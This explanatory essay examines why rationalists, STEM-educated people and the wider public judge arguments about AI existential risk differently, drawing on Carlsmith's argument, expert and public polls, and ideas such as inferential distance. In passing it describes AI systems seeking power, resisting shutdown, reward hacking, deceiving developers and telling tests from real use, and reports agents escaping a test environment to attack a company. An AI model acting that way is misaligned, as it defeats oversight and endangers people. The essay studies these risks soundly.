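# Why rationalist and STEM-oriented communities and the wider public receive arguments about AI risk differently

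## The communities, the public and the argument between them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the modern argument for taking that risk seriously comes from a small network of writers, philosophers and programmers, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, who worked on it for years before most computer scientists or politicians paid attention. The argument has since reached a far larger audience. Some people change careers because of it, some think it is science fiction, and some agree that the danger is real but carry on as before.

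The common description of the split as technically minded people against everyone else is misleading, because it treats rationalists and people with a technical education as one group and excludes both from the public, to which they belong.

The rationalist community is a network of people around the website LessWrong and related blogs. Its members try to reason with explicit probabilities and correct for cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgment. The community has no clear boundary and overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020, that share had fallen to 8.2%.

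People with training in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), or with jobs in AI, far outnumber rationalists. LessWrong had a little over 15,000 pageviews a day at the peak of its early years, according to its *History of Less Wrong*, while STEM graduates number in the millions in any large country. Technical expertise has not reliably led people to share the rationalists' fears. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe", along with their work on alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the attitude to the suspicion people feel towards somebody "trying to recruit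 you to their religion". She adds that safety research has become very popular with computer science students, so older accounts of academics' views may be out of date.

People in STEM also differ in how much they know about AI. Machine-learning engineers know how developers train AI systems, but chemists and bridge engineers usually do not. They share with machine-learning engineers only a general comfort with numbers and models.

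The general public means all the adults of a country, including scientists, engineers and, in principle, rationalists. A poll that compares STEM graduates with the general public therefore shows a smaller gap than one that compares them with people who lack STEM training.

### How AI became the rationalists' main concern

Concern about AI predates the rationalist community. In about 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgment, where he published most of the Sequences, a long series of essays on probability, language, physics, ethics and mistakes in reasoning. In February 2009 he used the essays to start LessWrong, a forum where others could also write. He hoped that readers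 who learned to think carefully about charity would donate to his institute, and some did. From 2010 to 2015 he also published a Harry Potter fan fiction meant to teach the same methods. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through the story.

In the Bayesian view that Yudkowsky defends in the Sequences, a probability expresses how confident a person is, so someone can put the chance of nuclear war this century at 10% even though the century can't be repeated. When new evidence arrives, that person should multiply the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, someone who gives a claim odds of 1 to 9 (10%) and then sees evidence that is three times more likely if the claim is true should move to 3 to 9 (25%). People who think this way treat the chance that AI disempowers humanity as an ordinary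 quantity that deserves an estimate, even a rough one. To a frequentist, who reserves probabilities for events that can repeat, it hardly makes sense to ask for the number.

Around 2013 the community spread out, and many core members stopped posting on LessWrong. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* cites the growth of the community's offline life in the Bay Area and competing projects. The history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives more weight to Yudkowsky's turn to fiction and to Scott Alexander, a regular contributor who launched his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, has continued it as Astral Codex Ten since January 2021. The Bay Area now had MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality (which began running workshops on reasoning in 2012) and many shared houses. In *Rat Traps*, a critical essay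 on rationalist writing, Sheon Han remembers the blogs as an influence on Silicon Valley that the mainstream press hardly noticed, and connects them with the people who later formed the AI company Anthropic.

The team that runs LessWrong gives several reasons for the site's interest in AI. The study of minds overlaps with the study of good reasoning, Yudkowsky's writings started the site, and many members wanted to improve the world and became convinced long ago that AI would matter greatly to its future. The team also says that its own main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well. A sceptic could argue that a forum that recruited readers through the essays of a founder who already feared AI would tend to attract people who found him persuasive. If so, its members' agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among careful reasoners who had gathered for another reason.

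Philosophers and funders carried the ideas further. In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom of Oxford popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. He published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their philosophical worries into five research problems that engineers could work on. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Much of the field's money has come from effective altruists. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder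 is also Coefficient Giving.

### The argument in six steps

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote out the core argument as a list of premises while he worked at Open Philanthropy. In plainer words, and with one premise split so as to separate what people do from what machines do, it goes like this:

1. AI systems may come to exceed the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion, and may make plans with a sound grasp of what power would do for them. (Technical.)
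2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and use such systems. (A judgment about people and institutions.)
3. Building a system that never seeks power in ways its makers did not intend will prove much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to use. (Technical.)
4. Some developers will release flawed systems anyway, under pressure of competition or because the system has deceived them. (A judgment about people and institutions, apart from the deception.)
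5. Some of the released systems will seek power over humans, because power helps with almost any objective. (Technical.)
6. Efforts to notice and correct the problem will fail, and humans may lose control for good. (Partly technical, since it depends on how capable the systems are, but largely a judgment about institutions.)

Carlsmith adds that such a loss would count as an existential catastrophe, which is a judgment of value.

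The case for step 3 starts from how developers build modern systems. Rather than writing goals into a network, they adjust it until its behaviour scores well, and it can score well for reasons they never had in mind. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the subject, offers evolution as a parallel. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced creatures who crave sugar and fat and invented junk food. Step 5 rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals call for some of the same means. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates them. By the same reasoning, a capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off.

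Carlsmith gives each premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones, then multiplies these to get the probability of the whole. In April 2021 he arrived at about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, and by May 2022 he had raised this to more than 10%. Small disagreements about each premise can change the result a lot. Among people who follow the argument and find every premise more likely than not, someone who gives each of six premises a 60% chance ends up with just under 5%, someone who gives each 80% gets 26%, and someone who gives each 90% gets 53%.

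MIRI's research leaders give a still higher estimate, a more than 90% chance of human extinction if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. Their confidence comes partly from a low opinion of institutions. They think AI companies are lax about security and not serious about alignment. They also doubt that even a well-funded crash programme could pick out the right solution, a task they call "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one".

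Specialists who know the argument well reject it at different points. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the danger requires a strong version of the thesis behind step 5, and that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version that strong. Showing that a thesis lacks support does not disprove it, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out about earlier critics. That paper also notes that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe only if the tendency were hard to remove before release and its effects were disastrous. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the reasoning of optimists. Four speakers held that people can oversee AI systems and shut them down, and two held that rival systems would keep each other in check. Both are objections to step 6. Three others argued that a superintelligent machine would be indifferent or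 curious, and so would have no reason to fight over human concerns.

Reviews of the evidence have not settled the matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted growing experimental evidence that models have deceptive abilities, including the ability to tell a test from real use. It still judged the evidence insufficient to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control.

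A listener who rejects the argument has therefore not necessarily overlooked something. A STEM education may well help with steps 1, 3 and 5. But someone who has watched an employer cut corners or a regulator overlook a scandal may judge steps 2 and 4, and much of step 6, at least as well as a physicist.

### Understanding, believing, caring and supporting

Researchers who study the response to AI risk measure several different things, and a person can show any one of them without the rest.

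Understanding the argument means being able to restate its steps, including why a machine might resist control without malice. The philosophers who dispute instrumental convergence understand the argument but are unconvinced. Other people can believe the conclusion without knowing the steps, because they trust someone who does or because they remember a film.

Belief is harder to measure than it looks because it comes in degrees. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe and called it "disturbingly substantive". If a pollster had asked him to answer yes or no to whether AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, he would have had to say no, and the pollster would have counted him as unworried.

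People who agree on the size of the risk can still differ in how much they care about it. Two people may both put the chance at 10%, but one leaves her job to work on the problem while the other stays occupied with everyday concerns such as rent. Some of that difference comes from what each can do about the problem, and some from how each weighs a small chance of an enormous loss.

Whether people support a policy also depends on what they think would work. Carlsmith leaves remedies aside. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, but a reader could accept all six steps of Carlsmith's argument and still doubt that governments would enforce it. Someone who has never encountered the argument may favour strict rules on AI because they worry about jobs, children or the power of technology firms. Public support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that the public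 has accepted the rationalists' case.

### Terms from survey research

Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they set priorities or vote, as distinct from the opinions they give when asked about it. Pollsters measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problems without suggesting any, or to rank AI against other issues. A direct question about AI is a poor measure because it prompts respondents to think about AI.

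A cultural worldview is a person's settled preference about how to order society. Researchers usually measure it on two scales. The scale from hierarchy to equality measures whether someone thinks people of different rank or sex should have different roles and authority. The scale from individualism to community measures whether they think people should fend for themselves or owe one another collective support. Respondents rate how much they agree with various statements, and researchers combine the answers into a score. Worldview often correlates with party, but these scores can also show differences among people who vote the same way or don't vote.

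For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, for instance from a list of postal addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who sign up to answer surveys, often for a small payment. Pollsters weight the volunteers' answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. An obvious possibility in surveys about AI is that people who fill in online surveys are more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education.

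Random selection also lets the pollster calculate how far off the result could be by chance alone. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. For 100 STEM graduates within that sample, the margin is about 10 points, so a poll that gives a precise national figure can be nearly useless for estimating what STEM graduates think.

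Opt-in panels work better for experiments. If researchers randomly assign volunteers to read either an argument about AI risk or an unrelated text, the difference between the two groups' answers measures the argument's effect on those volunteers, though other people might react differently. The rationalists' surveys of themselves use neither random sampling nor random assignment. The 558 users who completed LessWrong's 2023 community survey chose to do so, and nobody knows how their opinions compare with those of readers who did not take part.

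## How far experts, rationalists and the public disagree about AI

### Optimism about AI in general

Most surveys cover either the public or specialists, so comparisons between the two have to use answers to different questions. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asked both groups the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In August 2024, it surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel that it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. No complete list of AI experts exists, so Pew compiled its own from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. It emailed those who seemed to live in the United States, and 1,013 people completed the survey between August and October 2024 after confirming that their work concerned AI.

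The experts were far more hopeful. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. That leaves a little under four in ten people in each group, so mixed feelings were about equally common.

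The gap was wider still when people were asked how AI would affect them personally. Among experts, 76% thought it would benefit them, compared with 24% of the public, and 43% of the public expected it to harm them. The two groups were close on regulation. Just over half of each wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

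Pew Research Center chose conferences on business, policy, social science and ethics as well as research and development, so these experts are not all engineers. The results describe only the experts who replied, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession well enough to weight the answers. Comparing the experts' average answers with the public's also cannot separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of having made a career of it. Experts know more than the public about what AI can do, but they also earn their living from it, and someone who expected AI to do harm would be less likely to choose that work.

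Public concern has stayed high since then. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The expectation of job losses has risen more recently. In 2024, 64% of the public and 39% of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and by June 2026 the public figure had reached 71%.

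The expert figures are now two years old, and experts may have changed their minds too. A newer but very small survey gives no sign that their optimism has collapsed. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity on the whole, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French press report. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 10 points.

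### Estimates of the chance of extinction

Experts can expect AI to do a lot of good and still see a real chance of disaster. In the Cybernews survey, more than four in ten researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

A much larger survey asks specifically about extinction. Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and answers criticisms of its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by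 mistake.

The researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania points out that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything" and that a layperson has no consensus to defer to. The researchers do disagree about the exact number, but about three quarters of them gave at least 1%, which is a high risk for an outcome this severe.

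*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part and the median answer was 5%. The median doubled to 10% in little more than a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to pick round numbers for such estimates, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few answers change. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used in 2024, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

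The low response rate is a bigger worry, because nine in ten invitations brought no reply and researchers with strong feelings about the subject may have been keener to answer. AI Impacts also thinks the survey underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of them give high estimates of the chance of human extinction. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of safety staff, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes, so the interviews are a poor guide to what the average employee thinks.

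Rationalists are harder still to survey, because nobody has a list of them to sample from. MIRI's leaders, at the extreme, put the risk at more than 90% if governments do not act. An older survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, covered people who worked on AI risk, many of them at places such as MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the University of California, Berkeley. Their median answers to two questions about the risk were 20% and 30%. Not all of them were rationalists, and they had presumably chosen their work because they already thought the problem was serious.

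Their medians are two and three times the AI researchers' 10%, but the two groups' answers overlap considerably. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more, which would have placed them near the middle of the specialists in AI risk.

An audience at Harvard gave higher estimates of existential risk from AI than either group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was in the range from 40% to 60%, on a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The paper suggests several reasons for the difference from AI researchers: the audience had chosen to attend, the question included an extra phrase about AI advancing "unimpeded", people picked a range instead of writing down a number, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. LessWrong's surveys of its own readers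 also rely on self-selected respondents.

The questions behind the following figures differ, and only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| People working on AI risk, two questions | 20% and 30% | about 30% and 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

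Other alarming figures from experts concern disasters much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. A reader who took "catastrophic" to mean extinction would badly misunderstand what these experts expect by 2030.

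### What Americans say about human survival

Many Americans now express the rationalists' central fear, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of respondents were very concerned about this and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The poll followed a summer of alarming news. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. But a majority of Americans were already concerned before these events. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely. 

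The survey also found that 63% thought AI was likely to advance beyond human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post that calls the sample nationally representative. These older figures deserve less trust than Quinnipiac's, because YouGov relies on an opt-in panel while Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers.

These polls do not establish that the public is more frightened than AI researchers, because people can be concerned about a risk without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" YouGov asked about likelihood. An AI researcher with the median estimate of 10% could truthfully answer with the worried majority in Quinnipiac's poll and with the unworried minority in YouGov's.

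AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 46% said powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. That is somewhat more than the 38% of the public who were very concerned about survival, and much less than the 73% who were at least somewhat concerned. Which group looks more worried depends on whether "somewhat concerned" is closer to "substantial concern" or to little concern. The surveys also took place almost two years apart.

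These polls also don't show that Americans think about extinction often, because the interviewers raised the subject. Open-ended questions can produce very different results, even among specialists. In a separate study that Portfolio also describes, more than 4,000 AI researchers could name whatever concerned them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

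Something similar may be true of the public. Among the people in the YouGov poll who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Perhaps they don't connect a program that drafts emails with a machine that could destroy humanity, or see no point in giving up the program on their own. Some may also have ticked "somewhat likely" without much thought. Answering a pollster has no consequences for the respondent, so the answer is weak evidence of how much they care about an issue.

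### How the wording changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American polls on attitudes to AI. It uses only probability samples, because opt-in polls can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did.

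In all five polls, more people were negative about AI than positive, though the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. Pew Research Center asks how people feel about AI in daily life and lets them answer that they are equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 37% chose this middle answer, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac University Poll asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives and offers no middle answer. In September, 53% expected more harm, 34% expected more good and 13% gave no opinion.

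The negative shares are almost identical, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in the second poll. The middle answer cannot explain all of that difference, since one question is about feelings and the other about consequences. But the pattern suggests that many people with mixed feelings expect AI to do them some good and are uneasy about it anyway. An enthusiast could accurately report that a third of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and a critic that fewer than one in ten are more excited than concerned about it.

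In an October 2026 Ipsos survey that Roser includes, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

Experts and the public chose from the same answers in 2024, so wording cannot explain the gap between them. The comparison on extinction is much weaker, because researchers gave a percentage while the public chose a level of concern.

Experts are sensitive to wording as well. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others when every occupation could be automated. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the researchers' answers gave a 50% chance by 2042 for all tasks and by 2098 for all occupations. AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large, though definitions and phrasing may explain part of it. If phrasing can shift experts'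 forecasts by decades, we should not make much of a few percentage points in an estimate of extinction, which has never happened.

### What informed people disagree about

People who disagree about extinction might want different things, or they might want the same things but expect different events. *Why They Disagree* examines which is true of people who know the arguments. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview series. They had language models break down what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and premises, and sorted the premises into five kinds: present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values.

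The researchers then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for premises that contradicted each other. Some contradictions follow from others. For instance, two people may disagree about whether regulators will have time to act only because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. The researchers therefore separated out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

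About 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks people overstate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

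The same method gave a different result for AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners. A third of the contradictions in that debate were about values, because the speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. The debate was small, and the share of value disagreements was not significantly higher than one would expect from the premises. Still, the result suggests that the method can detect disputes about values when guests have them.

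One objection is that speakers often leave their values unstated. The study partly addresses this by having the models reconstruct missing premises, and 42.5% of all the value premises it found were reconstructed. It also cites an earlier project in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months and still disagreed mainly about what would happen and why. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how well the models classified the disagreements.

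Disagreements about values may also be unusually hard to see in debates about existential risk, because hardly anyone publicly argues that human extinction would be acceptable. They are more likely to appear when people decide how much risk to take in return for AI's benefits. AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Some of that split must come from different estimates of the danger, but two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could also disagree about whether to accept it for a benefit such as a cure for cancer.

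Podcast guests also do not represent the public well. Most of them have thought about AI for a living, and a host gives them hours to explain their views. An ordinary person who tells a pollster that she is very concerned about AI may have no chain of premises in mind.

### Similar worries with different causes

Americans who worry about AI and human survival often have a different danger in mind from the one rationalists describe. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of American adults were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The six-step argument is about the second danger.

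AI researchers rank the dangers much as the public does. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of researchers thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were this concerned about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, but only 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. In the Cybernews survey, the largest group of researchers (37.9%) named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and alignment problems ranked below both misuse and harm to the economy and institutions. Rationalists differ from both researchers and the public in worrying most about machines that act against their makers' wishes.

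The public also expects AI to advance more slowly than experts do. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, the public predicted less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. This makes it less likely that the public has absorbed the rationalists' argument, which starts from machines that outdo the best humans, because someone who expects slow progress should find that argument less urgent. People can fear misuse without expecting superhuman machines, and they can also distrust the companies' leaders, which most Americans do. These are averages, though, and the individuals who worry most about survival may also expect the fastest progress.

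The public is closer to the rationalists on AI policy than AI researchers are. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Cybernews survey, from about the same time, nearly 40% of researchers favoured slowing down and 15.7% favoured a temporary pause. People who agree about the pace may do so for different reasons.

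The public is therefore more pessimistic about AI in general than AI professionals are, but most Americans do not dismiss the rationalists' most extreme conclusion. Since so many already worry about human survival, a gap in knowledge would have to explain something narrower than outright dismissal, such as why they worry more about people than about machines, or why they haven't made the issue a priority.

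## The view that the public lacks the background to follow the argument

The simplest explanation of the gap is that most people have never learned the background that makes the argument about AI risk sound reasonable. On this view, a listener who says we could always unplug a dangerous machine says so because she hasn't heard why a machine with almost any goal might try to stop her, not because she has weighed the argument and found it weak. This would also fit the polls. People already know what criminals and dictators are like, so it takes little explaining that someone might misuse AI, but it takes several steps to explain why a machine might act against its makers without malice.

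### The knowledge-deficit view in science communication

Scientists attributed public disagreement to a lack of background knowledge long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the 1980s, scientists and governments in Europe and North America feared that a more sceptical public would mean cuts in research funding, and surveys were finding that many people knew little textbook science. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes how many concluded that people resist technologies such as nuclear power out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and would come closer to expert opinion if they understood the science. Researchers call this view the deficit model.

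This view has some merit. One quiz question in these surveys is whether ordinary tomatoes lack genes while genetically modified ones have them. Someone who answers yes has a mistaken reason to fear modified food, which a biology lesson could remove.

The view that the public lacks the background to follow the argument can support opposite conclusions about AI. An enthusiast can say that people fear AI because they know it from films, and would be calmer if they knew more. A rationalist can say that people neglect the danger of extinction because they don't know the argument, and that learning it would alarm them.

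### Inferential distance

The rationalist version of this view is more about arguments than facts. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion of an argument. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that people badly underestimate this distance because our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who had found an oasis had to explain where it was, but not why people should drink. In that world, a person who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thinks we still treat such claims with suspicion, although a scientific conclusion can now be a hundred steps from common knowledge.

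Speakers and listeners then misjudge each other. In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist defends evolution by saying that it is the simplest explanation. This carries great weight with physicists, who have valued simplicity since Newton, but other people may find it only mildly interesting because simplicity is little help with office politics or a broken car. The biologist seems arrogant to such a listener and, in turn, decides that the listener is stupid. Yudkowsky recommends starting from what the audience already accepts and justifying every step from there. He also warns speakers not to hint that they have special knowledge, because it sounds condescending.

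The argument about AI fits Yudkowsky's description well. A good answer to a listener who asks why developers don't simply program the machine not to hurt anyone has to cover how developers train a network, why a high score doesn't prove that the network has the goal they wanted, and why tests may not reveal a wrong goal. LessWrong's entry on *Inferential Distance* counts missing concepts as well as missing steps, and this answer needs at least two concepts that are new to the listener, training and the difference between a score and a goal. Someone who has known them for ten years can easily forget to mention them. People who brief politicians still draw on Yudkowsky's essay, and a May 2025 account of briefing more than 70 lawmakers about AI links to it.

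Yudkowsky gives no evidence for the evolutionary story, but his advice would be sound even if the story were false.

### Judging a claim by how absurd it sounds

A listener who can't follow an argument can still judge its conclusion by how strange it sounds. Yudkowsky calls this the absurdity heuristic in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, another 2007 essay. He grants that it usually works, since most things don't fall upwards. It fails when a person knows a law that overrides appearances, as with a helium balloon, or has abstract evidence against the first impression, such as a statistical study. It also fails for the distant future, because everyday life changes too much in fifty years for present appearances to be a guide. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years. Yudkowsky lists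 "machines thinking" among events that sound absurd, next to dead people coming back to life.

He also claims that, over the last few centuries, people who dismissed predictions as absurd would have done better to say "I don't know". Commenters objected that he had taken his examples from the predictions that came true. One remembered a list of forecasts from 1900, perhaps half of which were right or nearly right.

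How far to discount absurd-sounding predictions depends on how often they come true. Suppose one person gives every such prediction a 1% chance and another gives each one 50%, which amounts to saying "I don't know". Each person's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. The dismissive person wins as long as fewer than about 15% of the predictions come true. If one in ten comes true, he beats the person who gave 50% but loses to someone who gave 10%. Nobody has a fair sample of absurd-sounding predictions from which to estimate the real share. Strangeness may therefore be a decent reason to lower one's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but it is a poor reason to put the chance near zero and stop listening.

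In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander worries about people who stop listening, such as a man who rejects evolution because he thinks monkeys obviously can't turn into humans, and so never gets to the evidence. Alexander dislikes the suggestion that such a man can rely on other people to challenge him, because that means hoping they are less lazy than he is.

### Decoupling, from pretend telephones to public arguments

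People can also go wrong by applying what they know about the real world to a case that a speaker has asked them to imagine. The psychologist Keith Stanovich calls the ability to keep the two apart decoupling. Lucy Keer's blog post *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (Drossbucket, 2019) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by a psychologist named Leslie about small children who pretend that a banana is a telephone. Leslie proposed that the child's mind copies the thought "this is a banana" and alters only the copy, so the child's knowledge of bananas stays intact.

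Stanovich used the idea to explain how adults reason about hypothetical cases. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) call Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Stanovich and Toplak argue in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* that the key feature of Type 2 processing is the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one while working through it.

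One test uses two arguments of the same form. All living things need water, and roses need water, so roses are living things. All insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects. Neither conclusion follows from its premises. Almost everyone sees this with the mice, but Keer reports that a majority of university students accept the argument about roses, because they already know that roses are alive. People may make the same mistake about AI, rejecting a valid step towards extinction because they find the conclusion ridiculous, or accepting an invalid one because they already fear AI.

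In 2018, the blogger John Nerst extended the idea to styles of discussion. In the passages that Keer quotes, Nerst says that high decouplers feel entitled to have a claim judged on its own once they have said "by X I don't mean Y". He thought this habit came naturally to scientists, engineers and analytic philosophers, while novelists, journalists and politicians work with the associations that a decoupler sets aside. Nerst was writing about a quarrel over race and intelligence between the author Sam Harris and the journalist Ezra Klein. He thought the two men really disagreed about whether the subject belonged to science or to politics, a reading that Jacob Falkovich took up in Quillette (2018).

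An article in The Critic applies the distinction to a row over tweets by the biologist Richard Dawkins. High decouplers separated the claim that eugenics could work from the claim that anyone should try it. Low decouplers, whom other writers call contextualisers, thought nobody could separate the first claim from its context.

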